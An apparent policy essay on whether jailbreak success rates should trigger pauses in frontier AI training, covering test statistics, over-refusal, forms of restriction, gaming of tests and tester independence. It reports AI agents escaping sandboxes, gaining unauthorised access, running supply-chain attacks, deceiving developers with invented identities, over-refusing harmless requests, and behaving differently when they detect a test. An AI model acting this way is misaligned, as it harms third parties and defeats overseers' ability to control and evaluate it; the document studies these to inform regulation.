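Timm and colleagues tested hosted models, which users reach through the developer's servers, but not open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They point out that a company hosting a model can add defences beyond the model's training, and usually does. With an open-weight model, an attacker can interfere directly with how it produces answers, leave out any separate filter, or retrain it to stop refusing.

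A low attack success rate means much less for an open-weight model. If the developer runs the test with filters that downloaders can delete, the rate applies to a version that no serious attacker will use. Testers should instead attack the published weights and be free to modify them. The rate would then probably be close to 100% for anything the model knows how to do, and the two-part trigger would in effect depend on capability alone.

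That outcome is harsh on open-weight developers, who could not lower the rate by improving filters. Their main options would be to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models or to withhold the weights of the most capable ones. But the outcome reflects a real difference in risk, because the developer of a hosted model can fix a weakness for every user at once, while copies of published weights remain available after the developer has fixed the original. The law would also have to cover more than the "current flagship". Otherwise a company could host a well-protected flagship and publish an almost equally capable model without triggering the restriction.

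### Refusing legitimate requests

Developers can almost always lower the attack success rate by making the model refuse more, but it will then also refuse some people with legitimate reasons to ask. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of biology, where skills that speed up drug discovery could also make it easier to develop a biological weapon. When FAR.AI wrote its attack goals, its outside experts sometimes disagreed about whether goals in chemistry and explosives were harmful, since the same procedures can have industrial or educational uses.

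Tightening a limit can quickly increase the number of legitimate questions a filter blocks. In an invented example, 100 out of a million chemistry questions are harmful. A filter blocks 90 of those and 0.1% of the legitimate questions, or about 1,000. To meet a stricter limit, the developer adjusts the filter to block 99 harmful questions, but it now also blocks 2% of the legitimate ones, or about 20,000, so stopping 9 more harmful questions means blocking about 19,000 more legitimate ones.

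This may be worthwhile if a single harmful answer could contribute to a catastrophe, but it probably isn't for minor cybercrime. The break-even formula can account for it if the cost of the restriction includes what developers do to avoid it. A simpler protection is to also limit how often a model refuses questions it should answer, as China's standard does. The questions for that test should come from working chemists, biologists and security researchers, because a model can answer every ordinary question and still be useless to them.

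### The case for zero tolerance

For the worst harms, some people would reject any percentage above zero. If a pandemic would cause $10 trillion of damage, a hundred times the loss in the earlier example, the break-even rate falls from 5% to 0.05%. Jones and colleagues note that for high-stakes risks "even a single failure can be catastrophic". Timm and colleagues say that any universal jailbreak in a field with severe risks suggests a need for better safeguards. With a limit of zero, legislators also don't have to say how many successful requests for help with a biological weapon are acceptable.

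One objection to a limit of zero is that testers can't confirm a success rate of zero. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small chance of producing harmful output, including some that the model refuses on most tries. Suppose every attempt on a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With 300 goals and 100 attempts at each, the testers make 30,000 attempts, and the model has a 74% chance of passing a test that allows no successes. With 3,000 goals, its chance of passing falls to 5%, even though its safeguards are the same. A zero limit would also give developers a strong reason to argue for small tests and weak attackers, and one false positive from the judge could stop a training run.

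The need for better safeguards does not automatically justify a halt to training. Given AISI's record, a cut-off that allows no successful attacks at an expert's attack budget would probably stop every leading developer from training. Someone who wants that outcome could directly propose a ban on large training runs.

A limit of zero is more defensible for universal jailbreaks at a stated, modest attack budget. Two developers have met that limit in FAR.AI's test, and a universal jailbreak within that budget indicates a weakness that many people could exploit. For isolated successes in biology, the law could set a limit well below 5%, such as 0.5%, and have people confirm every success before it counts. Even with no successes, a test would need about 600 goals to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.5%.

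## Why the restriction would fall on training, and what form it could take

The most direct response to a model's weak safeguards is to restrict access to that model until its developer repairs them. The example rule instead leaves the model on sale and prevents the developer from training the next one. A legislature would have to explain why a weakness in one model should delay another, and then decide which kinds of training must stop.

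### Arguments for restricting training

A model can cause harm before its release, while only the developer's staff use it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case at OpenAI. Some staff had limited access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and the company paused that access after failures that its tests had missed. In one internal evaluation, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's own instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI restored limited access after adding tests based on these failures, training the model further and building a monitor that could interrupt it.

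Developers' policies only partly cover the period before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. A limit on training would close that gap, because staff couldn't use a model that hadn't been trained. But the failures at OpenAI came from the model's own conduct, not from a jailbreak. Internal use is therefore a good reason for rules that apply before release, but it does little to justify basing them on attack success rates.

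A thief can remove a model's safeguards, just as someone who downloads an open-weight model can. A stolen model with an ASR of 0% is therefore roughly as dangerous as an equally capable one with an ASR of 50%, so a rule aimed at theft should test how well the developer guards its weights. *Coordinated Pausing* includes containment and protection against theft in its response to a dangerous model, and suggests that these may one day require military-grade security.

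The best argument for tying an ASR to the next training run is that capability may grow faster than robustness. If the next model's help adds ten times as much to an attacker's chance of success, the ASR has to fall from 5% to 0.5% to keep the expected harm constant. Capabilities can also jump between models. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and told models to take control of its research domain. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so Astra might still fail against a well-defended company. Even so, the skill went from absent to reliable in one generation, and safeguards rarely improve that fast.

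A regulator could instead test the new model after training and block its release if the safeguards have fallen behind. A limit on training adds protection only if the finished model is dangerous even before release, or if regulators would find it too hard to block a product that a company had spent billions on.

A training limit also gives the developer a strong motive to fix its safeguards. If a new model would earn $1 billion a month, a three-month delay costs $3 billion, whereas the minimum fine in the 2025 bill, $1 million a day, would come to about $90 million. OpenAI says its own pause in 2026 put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. But a higher cost also makes the restriction harder to justify. In the earlier break-even example, raising the cost from $500 million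 to $3 billion a year raises the justified cut-off from 5% to 30%.

### Arguments against

Jailbreaks cause harm through access to an existing model. Suppose that 1,000 people a year seriously attempt to get help from a model with an ASR of 7%, and that the developer needs three months to repair it. About 17 people will succeed during those three months, whether or not the developer is training a successor. Withdrawing the model or blocking the dangerous topics would immediately stop most of those attempts. The US order on Claude Fable 5 restricted access for this reason. The example rule would barely affect a developer that plans no large training run for a year, however weak its safeguards were.

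*Coordinated Pausing* raises the related objection that it would be inconsistent to make a developer stop developing a dangerous model but still allow the developer to deploy it. The example rule has an even odder result, since it keeps the vulnerable model available and delays a successor that might be safer.

The developer may also be able to fix the weakness without changing the model, by improving its filters. This often takes much less time than training a new model. If better filters bring the rate from 7% to 4%, the hold has served its purpose, but the lower rate is weak evidence about the next model, which may need different filters.

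If the weakness is in the model itself, fixing it usually requires more training. A ban on all training would therefore prevent the developer from satisfying the rule, so any law of this kind needs an exemption for safety training. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes a pause that covers fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and training on people's ratings of the model's answers, yet it recommends both techniques for making the model safer during the pause.

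On balance, a high ASR is a good reason to restrict access and a weaker one to restrict training. A training limit makes more sense as a second step, for a developer that has had time to repair its safeguards and hasn't done so. By then the rate is also evidence about the developer, which is poorly placed to protect a more capable model if it can't protect its current one.

### Testing before the next model exists

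The example rule tests the current flagship in place of its successor, which doesn't exist yet. This lets testers attack the complete product, including its filters, before the new training run begins. But the successor may have new abilities and safeguards, and it may behave worse. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more inclined to go beyond its task without asking, as quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Testers could not have predicted this from a good result for GPT-6 Astra.

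Testers could instead attack a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, but what they learn would depend on the stage. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. A checkpoint from this stage has not yet learned to refuse, so attackers would probably achieve nearly every goal within its knowledge, and every developer would fail. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A checkpoint from late in RL is more informative, but by then the developer has spent most of the money and a thief could already steal a capable model. Testers would also need to attach the filters that the developer plans to use.

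Outsiders can test checkpoints if the developer cooperates. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, allowing them access to checkpoints when an assessment requires it, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

A smaller training run that uses the same methods is another possible substitute. When OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run in August 2026, it ran smaller ones to see how the models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Smaller runs cost less than stopping a big run halfway. However, some dangerous abilities may appear only at full scale, and those are the ones a regulator most needs to find.

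These substitutes work best together. A law could require a passing result from the flagship before a run starts, a test of a late checkpoint with its planned filters, and a test of the finished model before staff can use it widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar process, in which a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before release.

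### The steps of an evaluation-based pause

The trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* is a dangerous capability, but its five steps are the most detailed published plan for turning a test result into a halt:

1. Testers evaluate the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, stops deploying them and holds back related research.
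3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their own work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds protections.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold.

The paper leaves the thresholds open. It says the bar for stopping should be very high because a pause is so intrusive, but that missing a dangerous model would also be a serious error. It suggests a higher bar for resuming than for stopping, with harder and more varied tests.

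For an ASR, part of that higher bar follows from the statistics. The retest proposed earlier requires the upper end of the confidence interval to be below 5%, so attackers may achieve at most 7 of 300 goals, or 2.3%. A developer whose rate falls from 5.3% to 4.7% would therefore remain under the restriction, which prevents small changes in the result from switching it on and off.

A joint halt by several developers makes more sense when it is triggered by a capability test than by an ASR. If one large model is good at designing pathogens, others of similar size and training may be as well. Safeguards differ much more between companies, so a developer with an ASR of 2% has no reason to stop when a competitor's is 30%. The competitor's failure should instead lead to a warning, so that other developers can check whether the same jailbreak works on their models. Limiting the halt to one developer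 would also avoid some of the antitrust problems that, according to the paper, arise when competitors agree to halt work jointly.

*Coordinated Pausing* describes four ways to organise the scheme: public pressure alone, a contract between developers, a common auditor, or a legal requirement. It presents the common auditor as particularly promising, because one organisation would apply the same tests and thresholds to every developer. Under a contract, a developer could break the pause and pay the penalty. A law could impose stronger sanctions, but a legislature would probably take longer to change it if the test turned out to be wrong.

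### Four forms of restriction

| Form | What stops | Safety training that may continue | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on the next large run | New runs above 10^26 operations | Any smaller run, including further training of the flagship | The flagship passes a retest |
| Compute cap | Training beyond a fixed yearly amount of computation | Approved safety training, with its own allowance | The cap rises in steps as the rate falls |
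| Stop to RL only | RL on the most capable models | RL that teaches refusal or obedience, after review | Secured training systems and a passed retest |
| Prior approval | Every large run until the regulator agrees | Small safety runs under a standing permission | The regulator accepts the developer's evidence |

The hold is the easiest restriction to write into law and the easiest to evade. Because the example rule prohibits only the start of a run, a developer that expects to fail the test could start a run the week before. It could also train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, stop, and call the next 9 × 10^25 operations on the same weights a new run. The law should therefore count all the computation that goes into one set of weights, and cover runs already under way.

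A compute cap prevents some of these tricks, since splitting up a training run doesn't reduce the total computation. With a cap of 10^26 operations a year, a run of 3 × 10^26 would take three years instead of being banned. The regulator would need to see the developer's computing records. It would also need to lower the cap from time to time, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

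Stopping only reinforcement learning (RL) is a good response when the danger comes from how agents behave during training, but not when it comes from jailbreaks, because developers use RL to teach models to refuse, and much of a model's knowledge of chemistry and biology comes from pretraining, which would continue.

Under prior approval, a regulator can consider facts that the attack success rate (ASR) doesn't measure, such as how capable the next model will be and how well the developer guards its weights. But approval takes time and depends on the regulator's discretion. Two developers with the same ASR could get different decisions, and a developer could no longer tell from its own tests whether it may proceed.

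The exemption for safety training needs limits under any of these forms, or developers would describe ordinary training as safety work. A regulator could require that the data and scoring reward refusal or obedience, cap the computation at 1% of that used to train the flagship model, and compare the model's dangerous abilities before and after the safety training. If the flagship took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the cap would be 2 × 10^24.

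With the restriction on access coming first, the example rule could read:

> If a developer's flagship model exceeds both the capability threshold and the 5% limit in the same field, the developer must block or restrict the model's use in that field until it passes a retest. If the model has not passed within 90 days, then until it passes, the developer may not start or continue a training run above 10^26 operations, except for approved safety training.

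The 90-day period is also invented. It gives the developer time to repair the filters, or to retrain the model if better filters aren't enough.

### What set off the pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped training in 2026, and their reasons show which events they considered serious enough to stop for. OpenAI gave two reasons in its August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and there was preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's framework. OpenAI added that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

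Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. During that time it red-teamed and strengthened its research systems and expanded its monitoring. The company now expects staff who receive an alert about a likely serious violation to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work to the secured systems first, a practical version of the exemption for safety training.

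In September, OpenAI again paused training on its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI separately decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Astra was not among the models whose training was paused, and that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL. OpenAI's planned remedy for a badly behaved model therefore included more training, which a blanket ban would have blocked.

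Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A month earlier it had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks later in the year, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

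None of these documents gives a jailbreak rate as the reason. Red teaming played a part in OpenAI's August pause, but it tested the research environment that contained the models, not the safeguards against user misuse. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a rule based on its test would not have held back OpenAI's next training run. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes the conditions in developers' frameworks for halting development when protections are insufficient.

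In late September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. The condition for ending the halt resembles the one in the example rule, since both concern the quality of safeguards. But the request, as thezvi describes it, relied on incidents and on OpenAI's own warnings about the technology.

### Safety cases before training

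*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, and counts training as part of development.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that it can make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only RL, not the deployment of the finished model.

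The guidelines call for evidence on how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. A colleague first looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, undermines the safety case, the company activates a plan to pause every affected run.

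This procedure would probably have been more useful in 2026 than a limit on jailbreaks, because it covers escapes and unauthorised actions during training. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the case, judges it and decides whether to stop. The blogger thezvi also objects that only one layer of management holds the veto, and argues that an attempted violation should count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it.

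A developer can use an ASR as evidence in a safety case. It might claim that outsiders can't easily use the model to plan a chemical attack, and cite an ASR of 2%. If a later test gives 8%, that part of the case fails, and the developer has to stop the run unless it can show that other protections are sufficient.

OpenAI has since extended the idea to industry-wide thresholds. According to InfoCom, it proposed around the start of December that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI would base those levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. At the first level, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step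 reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the levels.

### A rate of unsanctioned attacks

The incidents behind OpenAI's pauses better support the alternative from the first section, a limit on how often a model attacks something outside its assignment. AISI published figures on this behavior on 28 September 2026. In a simulation, it gave models a security test and recorded whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. These were supply-chain attacks, which insert malicious code into software that other people will install.

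GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs, Astra invented identities to deceive developers or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

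This rate fits a training restriction better than an ASR does. The model's own conduct can cause harm during training and internal use, when no outside attacker is present. Testers can measure the rate on a checkpoint that has reached the RL stage, and the response to a high rate is fairly obvious, since the developer can pause RL that involves tools until it has improved the containment or the model. But the rate does not measure the risk of misuse. A model that never leaves its assignment may still help anyone who jailbreaks it, so a law would need both measures, with a high ASR leading to limits on access.

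Like an ASR, the result depends heavily on the test. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so the 29.2% does not describe the product customers use. Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A different reply might have produced a different rate. The main limitation, in AISI's view, is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. It might behave better because it suspects a test, or worse because it thinks nothing is real.

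OpenAI reports that in its own tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall, the reverse of AISI's ranking. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI's figure covers a broad range of behaviour and AISI's covers one kind of attack. Legislators would have to choose which measure a statute uses, and their choice would determine which model failed.

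An accident at AISI provides some evidence from outside a simulation. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs (8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 from GPT-5.6 Sol with its classifiers disabled. The 8% figure combines several models' results on a single challenge, so it isn't the rate of any one model. The accident still makes it harder to dismiss the simulated attacks as behaviour that occurs only when nothing is at stake.

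A low rate would also be weak evidence of safety. AISI used information from earlier incidents to assess the models, and it describes spotting new kinds of failure as an open problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The cut-off would raise the same statistical problems as before. If testers measured a rate of 6% over 100 runs, the 95% interval would extend from about 2.8% to 12.5%, too wide to decide whether a model like GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded a 5% limit. A measured 29% would have an interval of 21% to 38%, clearly above the limit. Long agent runs also cost much more than single jailbreak attempts. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6 Astra's median cost was $429 per solved run, although the attack there was the assigned task and so would not count as unsanctioned. At that price, 300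 runs would cost about $129,000, compared with $1,500 for 30,000 jailbreak attempts at 5 cents each. A large developer could easily afford this, but a regulator testing several checkpoints of every frontier model would need a substantial budget.

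## Who runs the test and how the figure can be distorted

A failed test could cost a developer billions of dollars by delaying its next model. The developer can avoid that loss by improving its safeguards, but it may be cheaper to lower the measured rate without making the model harder to misuse. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once rewards depend on it. An attack success rate is especially easy to distort because it depends on many details of the test, several of which the developer controls.

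### Training against the known test

A developer that knows the attack goals can train its model to refuse those specific goals. Suppose a test bank holds 1,000 goals, 600 of them have leaked, and the model now refuses all 600. Attackers still achieve 10% of the other 400. A test drawn from the whole bank would show a success rate of about 4%, so the next training run could start even though the safeguards fail on one in ten of the goals the developer hadn't seen.

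Maple and colleagues warn that developers can train on published prompts and tune a model's answers to satisfy a published judge. They cite research that found most public benchmarks stop being useful almost immediately after release. Nasr and colleagues showed that training on known attacks can still leave a model vulnerable to slightly different ones.

Keeping the bank secret only helps for a while, because the developer of a hosted model can read the messages that testers send. If testers use 300 goals per field every quarter, the developer would see 1,200 per field a year and get through a bank of 3,000 in two and a half years. Testers can slow this down by working through ordinary customer accounts. They can also make part of the bank public to check whether a developer is tuning its model to goals it has seen. MLCommons splits its general safety benchmark, which has more than 24,000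 prompts per language, into a public practice set and a private test set. If a model had a rate of 1% on the practice goals and 8% on equally hard private ones, the gap would suggest that its developer had tuned it to the practice goals.

### Refusing anything that looks like an attack

A model can also learn to recognise the style of a jailbreak instead of the danger in the request. This may have happened in the MLCommons benchmark. Three of the five larger models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the same requests in plain words, so their Resilience Gaps, which measure how much worse a model does under attack, were negative.

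Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, and their data can't show which is right:

- The models may have detected the jailbreak and refused because of it.
- They may have failed to understand the rewritten request. Some attacks disguise the request, and a model that can't decode it gives a harmless answer without any safeguard being involved.
- They may have given dangerous answers in a disguised form that the judge couldn't read.
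- They may really be robust, or the settings that control how a model picks its words may have affected the result.

The way the team filtered its requests may have contributed too, since it raises the baseline but not necessarily the rate under attack.

The explanations matter to a regulator because they imply different risks. If the model was confused, a more capable successor may understand the same attack and comply. If the judge missed dangerous answers, the model is already unsafe. If the model refused because of the attack's style, it is protected only until somebody finds a new style.

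Testers could distinguish between the explanations by also putting harmless requests into jailbreak wording. Maple and colleagues say they may test the two kinds of refusal separately in future. The next table shows invented results for two models, with one attempt per request.

| Request | Wording | Model P refuses | Model Q refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Plain | 1% | 1% |
| Harmless | Jailbreak | 4% | 92% |
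| Harmful | Plain | 97% | 88% |
| Harmful | Jailbreak | 97% | 98% |

Q fulfils 12% of plainly worded harmful requests. It still looks slightly safer than P on the usual measure, with an attack success rate of 2% against 3%, because it refuses nearly everything in jailbreak wording, harmful or not. The designated test should therefore count a plain request as one of the permitted attacks, which would put Q's rate at 12% or more.

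Maple and colleagues suggest that refusing prompts with known jailbreak features may do little damage to beneficial uses. This is plausible for scrambled text, which few people send for ordinary reasons, but less so for role-play, which was among the most effective types of attack in the benchmark and which many people also use to write fiction with a model.

The law should therefore pair the limit on attack success with a limit on the share of harmless requests the model refuses, as China's standard does. Maple and colleagues write that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". The harmless requests should include real users' requests for role-play, translation and code, since simple factual questions would not reveal Q's problem.

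### Choosing the filters, the version and the attackers

Measuring both rates in the same session also makes it harder for a developer to switch on stricter filters just for the test. In the earlier chemistry example, the normal filter blocked 0.1% of legitimate questions and the stricter setting blocked 2%. If testers mix 1,000 legitimate chemistry questions in with the attacks, the normal setting will block about one of them and the stricter setting about 20. Testers can send 1,000 similar questions from customer accounts a month later. If the filter blocked about 20 during the test but blocks only one or two now, the developer has probably changed the settings.

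The developer could also submit its most cautious version of the model for testing and give customers another, since it saves many checkpoints during training and may update a released model several times a year. The law should require a test of the version that most customers use. It could also require a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. An auditor could then compare the hash of the tested model with that of the model on the company's servers. The filters would need similar records, because a hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

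Hiring weak attackers may be the easiest way to distort the figure. FAR.AI's expert was far more successful than its random search, so a developer free to choose its attackers could get a low rate without breaking any rule. One protection is to have every team first attack a reference model with known weaknesses. If earlier teams achieved 60% of the goals on that model and a new team achieves 20%, the new team's results on other models are weak evidence of how well those models resist attack. The regulator could also assign teams at random and pay them from a common fund, so that a contractor wouldn't lose customers by succeeding.

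### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead when nobody is cheating, because the model may recognise it and behave differently, as AISI warned about its simulated attacks. In a jailbreak test, the official requests may share a style that the model has learned to associate with testing. If the model recognises a share *q* of the goals as a test and refuses all of those, then

measured rate = (1 − *q*) × rate in ordinary use.

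If the rate in ordinary use is 8% and *q* = 50%, testers would measure 4%, and the model would pass. If the model complies more readily in a test than in ordinary use, testers would measure too high a rate.

Testers can look for this effect by rewriting half of the goals to resemble real cases of misuse and comparing the attack success rates for the two halves. Rewriting a goal may also make it easier or harder to achieve, which would distort the comparison. The effect will probably also differ between models, so a regulator couldn't apply one correction to all of them.

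### Secrecy and the right to contest a result

Keeping the test secret makes it harder to train against but also harder to challenge. A developer that has to stop training will want to know which attacks succeeded and whether the answers were really harmful. If attackers achieved 16 of 300 goals, the rate is 5.3%. Removing one wrongly counted success lowers it to exactly 5%, which the rule allows, so the developer would have reason to legally dispute every doubtful answer.

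MLCommons has found a workable compromise for a benchmark. Maple and colleagues publish the general attack types, the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. They withhold the attacks themselves, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. They reserve the full record of prompts, responses and scores for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. One member organisation has reviewed how they implemented the attacks.

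This kind of access matters because tests contain mistakes. One attack used a Qwen model to write its prompts, and that model was also one of the eight that the benchmark tested. The team noticed this only after collecting the responses. Removing the attack would lower the Qwen model's rate by at most (1 − *R*)/10, where *R* is the rate with the attack included. The team found that this wouldn't change the model's grade. But for a model with an *R* of 30%, the correction could be up to 7 percentage points, which is more than the example rule's limit.

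Maple and colleagues also withhold each model's results for individual types of harm, because they can't yet give reliable margins of error for them. A rule with separate limits for chemical, biological and cyber misuse would need such results.

The regulator could mostly avoid the conflict between secrecy and appeal by never using the same attacks on a developer twice. After the test, it could hand over the successful attacks so that the developer could contest them or fix the weakness. The regulator would then use new attacks in the retest, which would require a steady supply of them. If an attack also worked on other companies' models, the regulator would have to withhold it until they had all fixed the weakness. In the meantime, an independent reviewer could examine the evidence on the developer's behalf. The regulator should also be able to contest answers that the judge marked as harmless,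 because otherwise appeals could only lower the attack success rate.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders any concrete way to report a jailbreak. For jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply to a programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed, though its newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is more open and needs no such agreement. Both companies grade the severity of the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers can't see. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to Grok's developer in October 2025, with evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

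Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, but he and Barton-Cooper report that companies dispute the severity of the flaws it finds and decide alone when to fix them. They give only one side's account and have a professional interest in outside testing, although the contract terms they quote are the companies' own.

These agreements would undermine the separate trigger for universal jailbreaks proposed earlier, since a researcher who had signed one might not be free to tell the regulator. The example rule would give developers another reason to play down reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose exceptions that let researchers notify governments, as well as appeals to an independent expert. Published statistics would show when a company's leaders overruled the expert. In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to receive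 and grade reports and notify every affected company. Their model is a coordination centre that has done similar work for software vulnerabilities since 1988. A regulator could then use the clearinghouse's grade instead of the developer's.

### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Main weakness | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Gains directly from a low rate | Already has full access, but must keep records that others can check |
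| Paid contractor | Wants the developer to hire it again | The model with its filters, a description of the safeguards, and enough attempts |
| Government institute | Depends on public funding and, without legal powers, on developers' consent | The same, plus checkpoints, a version without filters, and the right to test without notice |
| Independent auditor | Sees only what the tester recorded | Attack prompts, responses, judge's marks and version records, and the right to repeat part of the test |

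The developer should do most of the routine testing, because it knows its system best and can repeat a test after every change. But it shouldn't produce the official figure, which could come from a contractor or a government institute. Either one needs legal protection as well as technical access, because companies' usage policies forbid probing a model for harmful output, and a developer could close the testers' accounts partway through a test.

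An auditor can catch a careless or friendly contractor at modest cost. Suppose the contractor reports a rate of 4%, and the auditor has a stronger team repeat the test on 30 goals from the same bank. If the true rate at the required attack budget were 4%, the team would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of achieving six or more goals, so six successes would be a good reason to throw out the contractor's result.

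### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run a similar test since 1991, leading mock commando attacks on nuclear plants, according to Oil & Gas 360's *US nuclear power regulator phases out agency-led commando drills at plants*. Federal law requires these force-on-force exercises at least once every three years and requires the NRC to limit any conflict of interest that could affect the result.

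The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first toured the plant, studied its defences and wrote attack scenarios with help from military special-operations advisers. In a later phase, mock attackers tried to reach a "target set" and simulate its destruction. A target set is a group of equipment or operator actions whose complete loss would probably damage the reactor core or expose spent fuel. One group of guards used simulated weapons to try to stop the attackers, while another continued to protect the plant.

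That year the NRC ran 33 exercises in 18 inspections, one of them at a fuel facility. It judged 30 exercises effective, two ineffective and one marginal, meaning that the attackers destroyed only part of a target set. Since 2018, between zero and two exercises a year have been ineffective, eight in total.

Two failures in 33 exercises would be an attack success rate of 6%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 20%, so even the industry-wide result couldn't show whether the true rate was above 5%. A single plant had only two exercises every three years. If its defences failed one time in five, it would still pass both exercises 64% of the time. The NRC can't sensibly judge a plant by a percentage based on so few exercises, and instead treats each failure as an event that requires a response.

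The NRC responds mildly to an ineffective exercise. It grades security findings from Green (very low significance) through White and Yellow to Red (high significance), and its *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, automatically grades an ineffective exercise Green. The NRC then reviews the plant's corrections and runs another exercise. If the outcome is unclear, for example because the exercise controllers made a mistake, the NRC may review the corrections, watch an exercise that the plant runs, or run a new one itself. The NRC can order a plant to shut down if the number and severity of its findings justify that, but every ineffective exercise since 2018 has received a Green finding. Under an equivalent rule, an AI developer would have to repair its safeguards and take another test, but could continue training in the meantime.

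The exercises also have some of the weaknesses that an AI test would have to avoid. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity*, an older blog post about a year with one failure in 65 exercises, says that the NRC had given the plant's owner more than a month's notice. According to Power Magazine, the NRC gives notice for safety and so that the plant can organise a second group of guards. Neither reason applies to a chatbot test. The industry also manages the teams of mock attackers. According to NRC background material, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, runs one team, and two companies that own plants run the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both. Plants can also challenge a scenario before the exercise if they consider it unrealistic.

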